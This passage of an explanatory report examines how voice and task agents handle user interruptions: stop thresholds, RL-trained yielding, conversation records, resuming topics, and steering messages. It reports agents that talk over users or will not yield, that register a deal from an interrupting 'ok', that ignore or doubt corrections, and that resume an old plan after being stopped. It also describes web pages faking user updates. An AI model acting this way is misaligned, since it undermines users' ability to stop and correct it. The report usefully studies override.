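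The ratings are a poor guide to how well users can override an agent. Players learned less from the alien that ignored them, but were at least as satisfied with what they had learned. When asked afterwards which alien they preferred, 12 of the 20 pairs chose the one that yielded, and only three pairs chose each of the others. A company that tuned its agent only on likability scores could end up with one that users enjoy but cannot interrupt.

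In other studies, people rated interruptible agents more highly. *RESPOND* (2026) cites follow-up work in which people found agents that supported both interruptions and backchannels more natural, fluent and engaging than agents that took strict turns. Cumbal and colleagues also cite experiments in which an agent seemed dominant if it kept talking after an interruption and submissive if it yielded. Few people would mind submissiveness in software that can spend their money, though it may not suit some characters in games, such as villains.

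### Weighing a false stop against a missed interruption

A system could also decide case by case, by comparing the likely harms of stopping and continuing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out how to make this sort of decision for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the user's email and offered to schedule meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then chose the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

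The same method applies to a voice agent that hears a sound while it is talking. Let p be the probability that the user really wants to interrupt. There are four possible outcomes, each with a utility u:

| | User wants to interrupt | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops | u(stop, real) | u(stop, false) |
| Agent continues | u(continue, real) | u(continue, false) |

The expected utilities of the two options are:

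EU(stop) = p × u(stop, real) + (1 − p) × u(stop, false)

EU(continue) = p × u(continue, real) + (1 − p) × u(continue, false)

Only the differences between the outcomes matter. The cost of a missed interruption, M, is how much worse it is to continue than to stop when the user does want to interrupt: u(stop, real) − u(continue, real). The cost of a false stop, F, is how much worse it is to stop than to continue when the user does not: u(continue, false) − u(stop, false). Stopping has the higher expected utility when

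p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a false stop has a loss of 1 and a missed interruption has a loss of 9, the agent should stop whenever the chance of a real interruption is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. If a payment is pending and a missed interruption would have a loss of 99, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. Suppose the agent hears a muffled sound that has a 5% chance of being an objection. Stopping has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If the agent is describing the hotel pool, continuing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so it should continue. If it is about to pay, continuing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, so it should stop.

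A classifier is of little use when the threshold is this low. Luna's classifier labelled 17 interruptions as agreement, and three of them were disruptive. If that rate is typical, the agent should stop even when the classifier detects agreement, because about 18% is above both thresholds. The sample is tiny, but an "agreement" label could justify talking on with a payment pending only if such labels were wrong less than 1% of the time. Until a classifier is that accurate, the calculation gives the same result as the rule that the user's speech always takes precedence.

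The calculation also depends on what the agent does after it stops. If it takes an interrupting "ok" as consent to a deal, as some agents did in the freight study, a false stop may do as much harm as a missed interruption, and the threshold rises to 0.5. But an agent with a higher threshold would talk over many real objections. Barring the agent from treating such sounds as consent keeps the harm from false stops low.

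Horvitz included a third option, asking the user what they want, so LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked at middling ones and acted at high ones. A voice agent that asked "Did you want me to stop?" would be talking over the user again, but it could pause briefly and listen. Suppose such a pause costs 0.2 if the user did not want to interrupt and 0.5 if they did, because of the delay in stopping fully. With the original costs of 1 and 9, the agent should continue below a probability of about 0.02, pause between 0.02 and 0.62, and stop completely above that. An agent that can pause briefly should therefore react to fainter signs of an interruption.

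All these results depend on how bad each outcome is assumed to be, and someone has to choose those values. A seller might think that missing an interruption during a sales pitch does little harm, and the customer might disagree. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds. Horvitz also recommended giving users an efficient way to end the service, since a program acting under uncertainty will sometimes decide badly. A user could answer LookOut's offer with "go away", and it would disappear at once without calculating whether it should.

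### Messages the user is supposed to hear in full

Some products let developers switch interruption off for part of a conversation. In its developer documentation, *Interruption Handling*, Smallest AI suggests doing this for payment confirmations, legal disclaimers, safety information and one-time codes. Its agents are interruptible by default.

An uninterruptible message has a threshold of 1 in the formula above, which is correct only if missing an interruption does no harm. That is rarely true of the messages on the list. The exception is still understandable, since a user who misses half of a disclaimer may agree to something they would have refused.

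A payment confirmation can come before or after the payment. If the agent says "I'm about to charge 412 dollars to your Visa card", the confirmation is meant to let the user interrupt with "no, the other card". Switching off interruption there would keep the user from correcting the charge in time. After the payment, an interruption can no longer prevent the charge, but the user may still need to say "wait, I need a pen" before the agent reads out the confirmation number. The user may also need to interrupt when the agent reads out a one-time code. In either case, the agent can stop and read the number or code again, or send it as a text message.

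Users need to receive the information in a legal disclaimer before they agree to a purchase. If a user interrupts, the agent can stop talking, deal with the interruption, and refuse to complete the purchase until it has read out the rest. Users who keep interrupting then delay only their own purchase. Talking over them would not ensure that they took in the disclaimer.

The agent has the strongest reason to keep talking when it is giving safety information. If someone repairing a lamp says "mm-hm" halfway through "Don't touch the red wire", stopping could be dangerous. With a penalty of 20 for a false stop and 9 for a missed interruption, the agent should stop only when the probability that the user is interrupting is above 20 / 29, or about 0.69. Finishing a warning this short delays the user by only a second or two, but that justification doesn't extend to a ten-minute safety briefing.

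When interrupted, an agent can put a ticket purchase on hold and then finish a short warning. Much of the argument for letting it keep talking is about what the user needs to hear, and the agent can say that without continuing to act.

### Policies that systems learn by reinforcement

Instead of writing rules for yielding, developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a system when to yield. The system tries different behaviours, a program scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviours more likely. Whether the system learns to stop talking or finish therefore depends on how the program scores the results.

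Early systems tried to make conversations efficient. In *Importance-Driven Turn-Bidding for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Selfridge and Heeman (2010) had each party bid for the turn according to how important its next utterance was, and used reinforcement learning to set the importance. This worked better than two existing approaches in an artificial form-filling task. In *Optimising Turn-Taking Strategies With Reinforcement Learning*, Khouzaimi, Laroche and Lefevre divided each turn into very short steps and trained a separate module to make turn-taking decisions at each step, rewarding short dialogues and completed tasks. Bidding lets an agent keep talking when it has something important to say, as a good conversation partner sometimes does. But the agent sets its own bid, so a user who says "stop" could be outbid by an agent that rates its next sentence highly. Rewarding completed tasks has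 a similar problem, because a user who stops a task leaves it incomplete.

Recent work trains full-duplex speech models. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRin*, scored the model Moshi on two things: the share of its utterances that overlapped the user's speech by no more than a second, and the share that began within a second after the user finished. They multiplied the two scores, so that a model could not do well by being only quick or only polite. Training with a standard method still went wrong:

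| | Moshi before training | Standard method | ASPIRin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the turn while the user paused | 47% | 64% | 48% |
| Took the turn when it should at most have given a backchannel | 44% | 71% | 36% |
| Replied after an interruption | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Quality of those replies (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

With the standard method, the model learned to favor quick responses and talk continuously without yielding. It also kept repeating "you know". ASPIRin avoids most of these problems by training only the choice between speaking and staying silent, not the choice of words. But its scoring doesn't penalize the model for talking over the user for up to a second, and the results don't show how soon the model stops when somebody interrupts.

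Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, penalise that delay directly. Their method, DuplexPO, trains a model on short windows around the moments in recorded conversations when the turn changes, someone gives a backchannel or someone barges in. After a barge-in, the penalty is

min(1, max(0, ℓ − ℓ*) / H)

where ℓ is how long the model keeps talking, ℓ* is a period of grace, and H sets how fast the penalty grows. If the grace period were 0.5 seconds and H were 2 seconds, talking on for 1.5 seconds would cost 0.5, and anything from 2.5 seconds upwards would cost the maximum of 1. A model that has already reached the maximum therefore gains nothing by stopping sooner rather than later.

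The training worked well on the researchers' own measures, raising the share of turns that the model ended in time from 92.1% to 98.7% on one set of conversations and from 78.5% to 93.6% on another. When Li and colleagues instead trained the model simply to imitate dialogues built from human conversations, the figures fell to 78.9% and 63.0%, so copying people made the model worse at yielding, at least with this method.

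Even at the best of these rates, the system fails to yield about once in 77 times, which is tolerable when it is describing a hotel but not when the user says "stop" during a purchase. Li and colleagues also combine the penalty with rewards for starting promptly and giving backchannels, so good timing elsewhere can partly make up for a failure to yield. They acknowledge that the rewards may miss what the user intends, and that human timing has no single right answer. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* that the usual timing measures are too superficial to serve as reliable rewards. They trained a separate model to score a conversation's timing and content.

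*CharDuplex* (2026) points out that most of this training also uses recorded speech, so it has the same weakness as the benchmarks: the user cannot react to the model. *CharDuplex* replaces the recording with a language model that plays the user and reacts to each reply. It aims to keep a fictional character consistent, but the same method could train an agent on users who get angry when it won't stop talking.

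## Resuming a conversation after an interruption

After an agent stops talking to handle an interruption, it has to decide what to do with the rest of what it was going to say. The agent and user can only continue smoothly if they agree on what the agent said, how much of it the user heard, and which topic is now open. People rarely disagree about the first two when they talk to each other, because speakers hear their own voices stop. A voice agent can easily be wrong about both, because it generates its words well before the user hears them.

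### The record of what the user heard

A language model bases each reply on a record of the conversation so far. Suppose the travel agent has generated the message "The flight on the 15th leaves Oakland at nine and costs 412 dollars. Shall I book it?" The user breaks in after "nine" to ask "In the morning?" The agent says yes, and the user says "Great." What the agent does next depends on its record:

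| | The record keeps the whole message | The record ends at "nine" |
|---|---|---|
| "Great" looks like | A yes to "Shall I book it?" | A reaction to the departure time |
| The agent's next step | Buys the ticket | Gives the price and asks whether to book |

The freight agent that registered a deal after the trucker's "Ok" made the mistake in the middle column.

The remedy is to cut the record at the point of interruption, which OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, a guide for developers, calls truncation. On a phone call or a browser call, OpenAI's server controls the playback and makes the cut itself. With a third type of connection, a WebSocket, the developer's own program plays the audio and has to do three things:

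1. Stop playback when the server reports that the user has started speaking.
2. Note how much of the message it has played.
3. Send that time to the server, which deletes the rest from the conversation.

If the server has sent eight seconds of speech and the user has heard three, the program reports 3,000 milliseconds. If a developer leaves out the third step, the agent will stop speaking when interrupted but still act as if it had told the user the price, and nobody will notice until the user says something like "Great."

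Text is harder to cut than audio. OpenAI's model can't match its transcript precisely to its speech, so truncation doesn't produce a transcript that ends at the right word. In *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation*, a developer working on phone calls, such as bakery orders, describes receiving text for speech the caller never heard. LiveKit estimates how much of the text the agent has spoken, but according to *Chat context contains text that wasn't spoken due to interruption*, a thread on its forum, the estimate can be off by a word or two, especially in languages other than English. Documentation from the speech company Deepgram, also called *Interruption Handling*, describes a system that returns both the text spoken before the cut and the text remaining. An agent can use the remaining text to plan what to say next, as long as it keeps that text out of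 the conversation record.

An error of a word or two matters if the user interrupts near the price. Even with an exact record of playback, the agent can overestimate what the user heard, because the user was already talking during its last few words. The agent should therefore assume that the user missed any important detail near the interruption, and repeat it. Repeating the price takes a second or two, while wrongly assuming that the user heard it could cost them 412 dollars.

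### Interruptions as segments inside an unfinished one

An accurate record doesn't settle which topic is open. The classic account of how speakers keep track of this is Grosz and Sidner's *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986). They divide a conversation into discourse segments, as Strayer and Heeman later did, and model the speakers' attention as a stack. When speakers start a segment, they add an item to the top of the stack that contains the segment's purpose and the things under discussion. When they achieve that purpose, they remove the item, and whatever was beneath it becomes the current topic again.

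If the agent is describing a flight and the user asks about visas, the visa question goes on top of the flight in the stack. Once the agent has answered, the flight is on top again, because the user still hasn't chosen one. In Grosz and Sidner's account, people return to a topic after an interruption because its purpose is still unmet, so they need no special rule for returning.

They distinguish three kinds of interruption:

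- **True interruption.** The new purpose has nothing to do with the old one. Someone describing how John left the groceries breaks off to tell some children to stop what they are doing, then continues "and I put them away after he left". "Them" means the groceries, because the children left the stack when the aside ended.
- **Digression.** The purpose is new, but something carries over from the old topic, as in "Speaking of Bill, that reminds me, he came to dinner last week".
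- **Flashback.** The speaker realises that something else should have come first. A person entering facts about an employee called Bill says "Whoops I forgot about ABC", describes the company ABC, and then says "Now back to Bill."

A user who interrupts with "I forgot, my sister's coming too" is making a flashback, because the agent needs the number of passengers before it can choose a flight. Grosz and Sidner do not count a clarification such as "which airport?" as an interruption, because it has the same purpose as the segment before it.

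Under this account, the agent returns to what it was saying only if its purpose is still unmet. If the user says "thank you" over the end of a booking confirmation, the agent has nothing left to achieve, so it should drop the rest of the sentence. The account is less helpful when a user gives up on a purpose, because Grosz and Sidner assume that an item normally leaves the stack only when the speaker has achieved its purpose. An agent that followed this strictly would keep returning to the hotel after the user had said "forget the hotel", so a designer has to let users remove items too.

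Walker and Whittaker found signs of this nesting in how people use pronouns. In one of their calls about money, a speaker mentions an amount on "their tax return". The other asks "400 for the whole year?" and gets an answer. The first speaker then continues, "now if indeed they pay the $2000 to your wife", where "they" still refers to the people mentioned before the question. Walker and Whittaker therefore treat the question as a segment inside a longer segment.

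In the calls about money, pronouns also referred back far more often after an interruption than after an abdication. In the software support calls, though, the difference was small enough to be due to chance (8 of 48 third-person pronouns, compared with 4 of 50). Walker and Whittaker caution that the pattern of control doesn't show how the talk after an interruption relates to the talk before it. That relationship depends on the topic or the speakers' purposes, so an agent can't assume that the user wants to return to the earlier conversation just because the interruption is over.

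Walker later proposed replacing the stack with a cache, a limited memory in which older material fades. Grosz and Gordon (1999) replied that her evidence, some of it from conversations with interruptions, had not shown the cache to be better. The choice matters after a long interruption, when the old topic would still be on a stack but might have faded from a cache. Whichever model is right, an agent can keep a perfect stack of its own and still allow for the user having forgotten the topic.

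### How people signal a switch and a return

In *An Investigation of Interruptions and Resumptions in Multi-Tasking Dialogues*, Yang, Heeman and Kun (2011) studied card players who sometimes had to break off their game to ask each other about a picture. The players began 76 of the 208 switches to the picture with a word or sound such as "oh", "wait", "um" or "now". On average, a player began 12.7% of these switches with "oh" or "wait", compared with 5.7% of their other remarks.

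Yang and colleagues also compared the pitch of "do you have...?", which players often asked in both games. All 12 players used a higher average pitch when switching to the picture game, and pitch was higher still when they interrupted in the middle of a discussion about a card. The researchers suggest that it takes a stronger signal to pull a listener away from something absorbing.

A program could detect these signals, but they are not reliable enough on their own. In a balanced test, the best program used pitch, loudness, timing and the state of the card game, but not the words. It caught 79% of the switches and wrongly flagged 23% of other remarks. The players made over 4,000 other remarks, so at those rates about six out of seven alarms would be false. An agent could use a rise in pitch as a hint that the user is changing the task, but it would need the words to be sure.

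People often return to an interrupted task without a reminder. Picture games interrupted players' discussion of a card 115 times. Afterward, the players restated the last remark 34 times, went over all their cards again 9 times, and otherwise mostly just continued. One player asked what the other had for a straight, broke off to ask about a red circle, and then got the answer to the first question without repeating it. But each picture game took only a couple of turns, and both players knew when it was over.

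The longer an interruption lasts, the more help people need to resume the conversation. In the study reported in *Now, where was I?* (Villing, 2010), eight people drove in pairs and interviewed each other, breaking off whenever the driver needed directions. Interruptions lasted 3.5 turns on average when speakers resumed without repeating any words from before the interruption, and 11.5 turns when they repeated some. After more than 12 turns, speakers always repeated some. The reminder could be as short as one word. After 13 turns about directions, a passenger returned to the subject of the driver's favourite band by saying only its name, "Wolfmother".

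Villing suggests that a system should continue directly after an interruption of up to four turns, and repeat a keyword or two after a longer one. The exact cut-off is uncertain because the study had so few speakers, and Villing notes that people can help the listener through emphasis in ways that computers of the time could not. Passengers never resumed the interview when measurements of both the driver and the driving indicated a heavy workload, so Villing would let a busy user decide when to resume.

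Speakers also have phrases for announcing a return. Grosz and Sidner list "anyway", "in any case" and "now back to", and Villing's speakers used "Alright" and "Well, as I said". "Now" alone is ambiguous because it can introduce either a new topic or an old one. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier system, GoDiS, that announced its returns. If a user looking for the price of an air ticket broke off to ask about a visa, GoDiS answered and then said it was "returning to the issue of price".

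Saying "Back to the flight on the 15th" sounds stilted, but it shows the user which topic the agent is treating as open, so the user can object before the agent acts on it.

### When the interruption changes the facts

An agent can return to the right topic and still say the wrong thing if it hasn't taken in what the user said. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether speech models revise an answer when the user interrupts with new information. Language models planned the conversations and wrote the user's words, and a speech program read those words aloud in voices cloned from actors. The first exchange ran without interruption, but in later ones the user interrupted a fixed time after the model started speaking, for instance to say that their budget had shrunk.

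When an automatic checker flagged a failure, the researchers replayed that exchange to the other models. Human reviewers discarded unrealistic conversations and wrote a list of requirements for each of the rest, and a model passed only if it met all of them. Most failures were of three types:

| Type of failure | Example from *EchoChain* | What a travel agent might do after "no, the 15th" |
|---|---|---|
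| Contextual inertia: the new information doesn't change the answer | Acknowledges that the user wants to avoid caffeine, then recommends a drink that contains it | Says "Sure, the 15th", then describes the flight on the 14th |
| Interruption amnesia: earlier requirements disappear | Stops giving times in two time zones | Finds a flight on the 15th but forgets that the user wants an aisle seat |
| Objective displacement: the original request disappears | Answers an added question but never finishes a comparison of regulations | Confirms the new date but never gives the price |

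In objective displacement, the agent fails to make the return that Grosz and Sidner describe. Contextual inertia is the most dangerous failure for override, because the reply "Sure, the 15th" gives the user reason to think the correction worked.

None of the four models passed even half of the 200 conversations:

| Model | Passed | Contextual inertia | Interruption amnesia | Objective displacement | Other failures |
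|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5% | 42 | 39 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-realtime (August 2025) | 45.0% | 29 | 45 | 35 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 26.5% | 73 | 53 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 16.5% | 38 | 65 | 64 | 0 |

These failure rates don't represent everyday use, because the test included only conversations that at least one model had seemed to fail. The pass mark was also strict. Grok Voice Agent met 85.5% of the individual requirements, and even Gemini Live met 64.8%. OpenAI has since released gpt-realtime-2, so the table is a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often current models fail.

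To measure how much the interruptions contributed to the failures, Modi and colleagues took 48 of the conversations and gave the models the same information after the models had finished speaking. Failures fell from 92 to 55. Interruptions therefore made the task harder, but a model that handled them perfectly would still get many of these revisions wrong. The test covers only conversation, since the simulated users had instructions not to ask for bookings or purchases.

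### Resuming, restarting or abandoning

After an interruption, an agent can resume what it was saying, restart it with new information, or abandon it. The right choice depends on whether the user still wants what the agent was providing and whether the facts behind it are still true.

After an interruption, the agent should resume what it was saying if the user still wants to hear it and the facts haven't changed. If the user interrupts a flight description to ask "which airport?", the agent can answer and go on to the price. If the exchange about airports has run to ten turns, the agent should first remind the user which flight it means.

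The agent should **restart** its message if the user still wants it but the interruption has changed a fact it depends on. If the user interrupts a message about a flight on the 14th with "no, the 15th", the rest of that message is useless. The agent needs a new flight and a new price, but it should keep whatever the change doesn't affect, such as the aisle seat. If the record of what the user heard includes the price for the 14th, the agent should point out that the new price is different. Otherwise, it can just give the new price.

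The agent should **abandon** the interrupted subject if the user already has what they wanted or no longer wants it. If the user says "I've already booked a flight," the agent has no reason to finish describing one. "Stop" is harder to handle for an agent that relies on the stack, because the user still has no ticket and the booking looks unfinished. The agent should leave the subject alone until the user brings it up again.

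## Changing a task while the agent is working on it

If a user says "stop" while an agent is making a booking, the agent should stop working on it. If the user instead sends a steering message such as "no, the 15th", the agent should continue the booking with the corrected date. A steering message has no effect until the agent reads it, which may take a while if the agent is busy.

### When the message reaches the agent

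An agent built on a language model works in a loop. A program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with one or more tool calls, such as a fare search or a purchase. The program carries these out and sends the model the results. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool, which ends the turn. The model can't see a new message while a tool is running or while it is partway through a reply, so the program has to do something with the message in the meantime. It has three options:

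- **Queue it.** The model receives the message after the turn ends.
- **Insert it.** The program adds the message to the conversation the next time it sends the model a request, within the same turn.
- **Cancel the current step.** The program aborts whatever the model or the tool is doing and delivers the message at once.

Suppose the travel agent is about to buy a ticket for the 14th, and the user types "no, the 15th":

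| | The agent is still comparing fares | The agent has just sent the purchase request |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Buys the ticket for the 14th and finishes the rest of the plan before reading the message | Same |
| Insert | Finishes the comparison, then reads the message before buying | Completes the purchase, then reads the message before doing anything else |
| Cancel | Abandons the comparison and reads the message | Tries to abort the purchase, which may or may not work |

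Queueing suits a message that adds a job for later, such as "then book me a taxi", but it is the wrong choice for a correction. Insertion works well if the user speaks up at least one step before the mistake.

According to GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers who build on its Copilot coding agent, Copilot queues messages by default, but developers can choose to insert a message into the current turn instead. If the model has already committed to a tool call, an inserted message takes effect only after that call finishes. If the turn ends first, the message moves to the front of the queue. GitHub recommends insertion when the agent is about to make a mistake, but suggests aborting the turn and starting afresh for a big change of direction. It also warns that several corrections in quick succession can make the agent's work worse.

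Many other coding agents now insert messages by default. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* says that in Codex, Enter adds a message to the current turn and Tab queues it for the next one. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* and Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code* describe the same default, with queueing as an option. *Steer, Don't Queue* explains that the coding agent Amp switched from queueing to insertion so that it would act on feedback sooner. Amp still holds requests to publish or review the work until the turn ends, since users usually want the agent to finish first.

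The names of these options are confusing. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a guide to Claude Code, says that Claude Code queues messages sent while the agent is working. But if tools are running, it passes the message on as soon as they finish, within the same turn, which most other makers would call steering. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* uses "steering" to include lining up the next action. In a forum post, *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, one user reports that steering messages in the Codex app waited until the turn had finished. A user who expects a correction to arrive immediately may therefore see the agent continue with the old plan and not know whether it has read the message. Claude Code deals with this by showing messages in grey until the agent starts responding to them.

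Interrupting an agent does not always stop the work it has started. In Claude Code, pressing Escape interrupts the turn and then delivers any waiting messages. Pressing Control+Enter also delivers them right away, but any running work that can move to the background continues there. This is convenient when the agent is testing code, but a booking agent with the same design could discuss flights on the 15th while still buying a ticket for the 14th. Kiro's *Queue steering* describes a mode in which messages wait for the next safe point in the agent's work, and a key that cancels the work and redirects the agent.

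An agent may also return to its old plan after the user cancels a step. In another forum post, *Codex "Stop" works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction*, a user reports that Codex stopped when they pressed Escape. But after they gave it new instructions, it went back to the old plan and kept repeating a step that had already failed. This is one user's account, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

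When a message arrives, a booking agent that uses insertion could let harmless steps such as fare searches finish but hold back new purchases until the model has read the message. The agent's program wouldn't need to understand the message to do this, and an irrelevant remark would delay the purchase by only a few seconds. A purchase request already sent would still need cancelling.

Programmers are especially likely to interrupt an agent just after seeing its plan, so showing the plan early also helps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a version of ChatGPT that shows a plan at the start so users can redirect it while it works.

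### Changing a problem the model is already thinking about

Some products let the user intervene while the model is still reasoning. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button that lets users add information to a long-running query without restarting it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle such interruptions.

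They first had each model solve a maths or programming problem undisturbed, to find out how long its reasoning was. They then cut the reasoning off at a fraction X of that length, between 10% and 90%, inserted an interruption i, and let the model continue. They measured accuracy as

A_i(X) = Pr(a′ = a* | X, i)

where a′ is the model's answer after the interruption and a* is the correct answer. If a model interrupted 30% of the way through its reasoning gets 62 of 100 problems right, its accuracy at X = 0.3 is 0.62.

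They used three kinds of interruption, and each had a typical failure. The figures in the last column are for interruptions at the 30% point:

| Interruption | What the researchers inserted | Typical failure | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | A marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer | Reasoning leakage: the model goes on reasoning inside its answer | Answers up to 10 times as long |
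| Soft | A note that the user wants an answer as soon as possible | Panic: the model abandons its reasoning and answers wrongly | Over 90% of new errors |
| Update | A correction to the problem | Self-doubt: the model distrusts the correction and keeps to the old version | About 80% of errors |

Models usually did better the later a hard interruption came, so a user who cuts the reasoning short can often get a useful partial result. But the interruption did not always stop the reasoning. In one programming task, the model continued its reasoning in comments that filled its code, so a user who wanted an immediate answer would have had to wait for them.

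Soft interruptions did little harm on easy problems but reduced accuracy by up to 30% on hard ones. Wu and colleagues counted a model as panicking if it ended its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it had left. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of runs when hurried at the 30% point, but in only 4.6% at the 90% point, when it had nearly finished. The share of errors due to panic is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers also attribute up to 80% of the lost accuracy to it. Their wording may have contributed to the panic, since they inserted the request into the reasoning as if the model had written it, including a promise to answer "without delay". Still, a travel agent told to hurry up might panic and skip comparing fares, when the user wanted it to compare them faster.

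Updates to the task are closest to a user's correction such as "no, the 15th". The researchers altered a problem so that it had a different answer, let the model start on it, and then sent a correction that restored the original problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In one programming problem, a jury gave each band a score from 0 to y, and the correction changed the minimum score to 1. The model noticed the correction but kept returning to the version it had seen first, unsure which was correct.

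The correction worked better with a short addition, again in the model's own voice, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user and now needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the problem on two sets of easier maths questions and reduced it on AIME, though Qwen3-8B still handled updates to programming tasks poorly. Continuing after an update also usually took less reasoning than starting again. With the addition, GPT-OSS-20B never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning on programming problems, whereas restarting at the 90% point would have brought the total to about 190%.

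The addition would be risky if anyone other than the system could write it. An agent that reads web pages should distrust text that is merely worded as an update from the user, because a malicious page could contain the same words. The program can identify which messages really came from the user, so it should label them in a way a web page cannot copy.

These results probably overstate how often today's coding agents doubt a correction. Wu and colleagues mostly inserted updates into the model's own reasoning, whereas Copilot waits for the next request and presents the correction as a new user message. When the researchers ended the reasoning and sent the update as a user message, the models did better than when the update was inserted into the reasoning by itself, though slightly worse than when it was inserted with the added assurance.

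The main results also concern small open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, whose reasoning anyone can edit. Larger models failed too, and GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than GPT-OSS-20B (in 52.8% of cases compared with 30.7%). Outsiders can't edit the reasoning of closed models, so the researchers could only approximate the test on GPT-5.4-Mini by turning off its internal reasoning and having it reason in its answer instead. All three failures appeared, but the model may behave differently when it reasons normally.

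### Changing a task on a website

When a model learns of a mistake in a maths problem, it only has to revise its reasoning, but an agent on a website may also have filled in forms and changed settings because of the mistake. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) study this problem with InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 tasks on five websites: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, a shop and a shop management system.

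A language model rewrote each task as a flawed first request and a later message that put it right, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They did this in three ways:

- **Addition.** The first request leaves out a necessary detail, and the message supplies it.
- **Revision.** The first request contains a mistake, and the message corrects it.
- **Retraction.** The first request includes an unwanted condition, and the message removes it.

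The agent first carried out the flawed request to the end. The researchers then replayed its actions and delivered the message 60% of the way through, so if the first run took 15 actions, the message came after the ninth. From there the agent continued by itself. They plotted its success as a curve:

SR(k) = (tasks completed within k actions after the message) / (all tasks)

On additions, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks after 10 further actions and about 55% after 30. The other models' completion rates also levelled off after about 10 actions, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then usually didn't adapt later.

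The table shows how many tasks each model completed in the end. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the message:

| | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
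| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Revisions are the best evidence that agents used the message, because agents almost never completed the revised tasks without it. Retractions are weaker evidence, because Opus completed 30% of the tasks with a retraction without learning that the user had dropped a condition.

It is harder to tell how much the interruptions contributed to the failures, because Zou and colleagues did not compare these results with runs in which the agent had the full, correct request from the start. Opus might have failed many of the same tasks anyway, just as the speech models in *EchoChain* often failed even when nobody interrupted them.

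In one failed run, the user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent had already entered a starting point on the map when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. The agent noted this but left the old starting point in the "From" field, so its answer described the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and had the map recalculate both routes before answering. An agent that books travel could fail in the same way by agreeing to the 15th while the booking form still contained the 14th, so it should check the form against the latest request before it buys anything.

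The strongest model, Opus, did not do worse when messages came later. It succeeded 47% of the time when the message came 20% of the way through the task, and 57% when it came at 80%. The researchers conclude that smaller models do worse with later messages, but their evidence is doubtful. The published scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four message timings, which looks like a copying error.

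Another test spread the necessary information over up to three messages. Opus completed 21% of tasks after one message and 42% after three, as expected, since it lacked part of the request until the last message arrived. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three. That is a difference of only one task, but the researchers interpreted it as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

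For user override, InterruptBench's most important limitation is that its interruptions only add to or correct what the agent knows. They don't invalidate the progress it has made, and even a retraction removes only a condition, not the goal. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent stops. An agent could spend its first three actions after the message finishing something the user no longer wanted and still succeed, as long as it eventually reached the right result. In a real booking, one of those actions might be a purchase. The benchmark also delivers every message between two actions, so it doesn't test interruptions during an action.

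The models in the table date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Current agents would probably complete more of these tasks, but a higher score would not show that they stop when the user wants them to.

### What an agent owes a user who withdraws a goal

A user who says "forget the trip" withdraws the whole goal, a case that neither benchmark covers. One way to decide what the agent should do is to treat the trip as a joint commitment, a goal that the user and agent have taken on together. *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2005) describes an assistant designed on this basis.

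In their example, a user says, "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class." The user might be expressing a wish, mentioning something they are already doing themselves, or proposing that the assistant help. The assistant favours the last interpretation because helping is its job. The part of the program that handles conversation can't agree to the proposal, so it passes it on as a suggestion to the Task Manager, which makes all the commitments. If the Task Manager accepts, the assistant is committed to the purchase and pursues it until it achieves or abandons the goal.

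The user and the assistant must also agree on some details of a joint goal. Before buying the projector, the assistant has to settle the budget with the user. If they have already agreed on a figure, it moves on. Otherwise, it reports any figure it has committed to. If there is none, it proposes one it prefers or, failing that, checks one it thinks the user wants. If it has none of these, it asks the user for a figure.

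A flight date is one such detail. When the user says "no, the 15th", they still want the trip but no longer agree to the 14th. There is no agreed date until the agent accepts the new one, so it should wait until then to buy a ticket.

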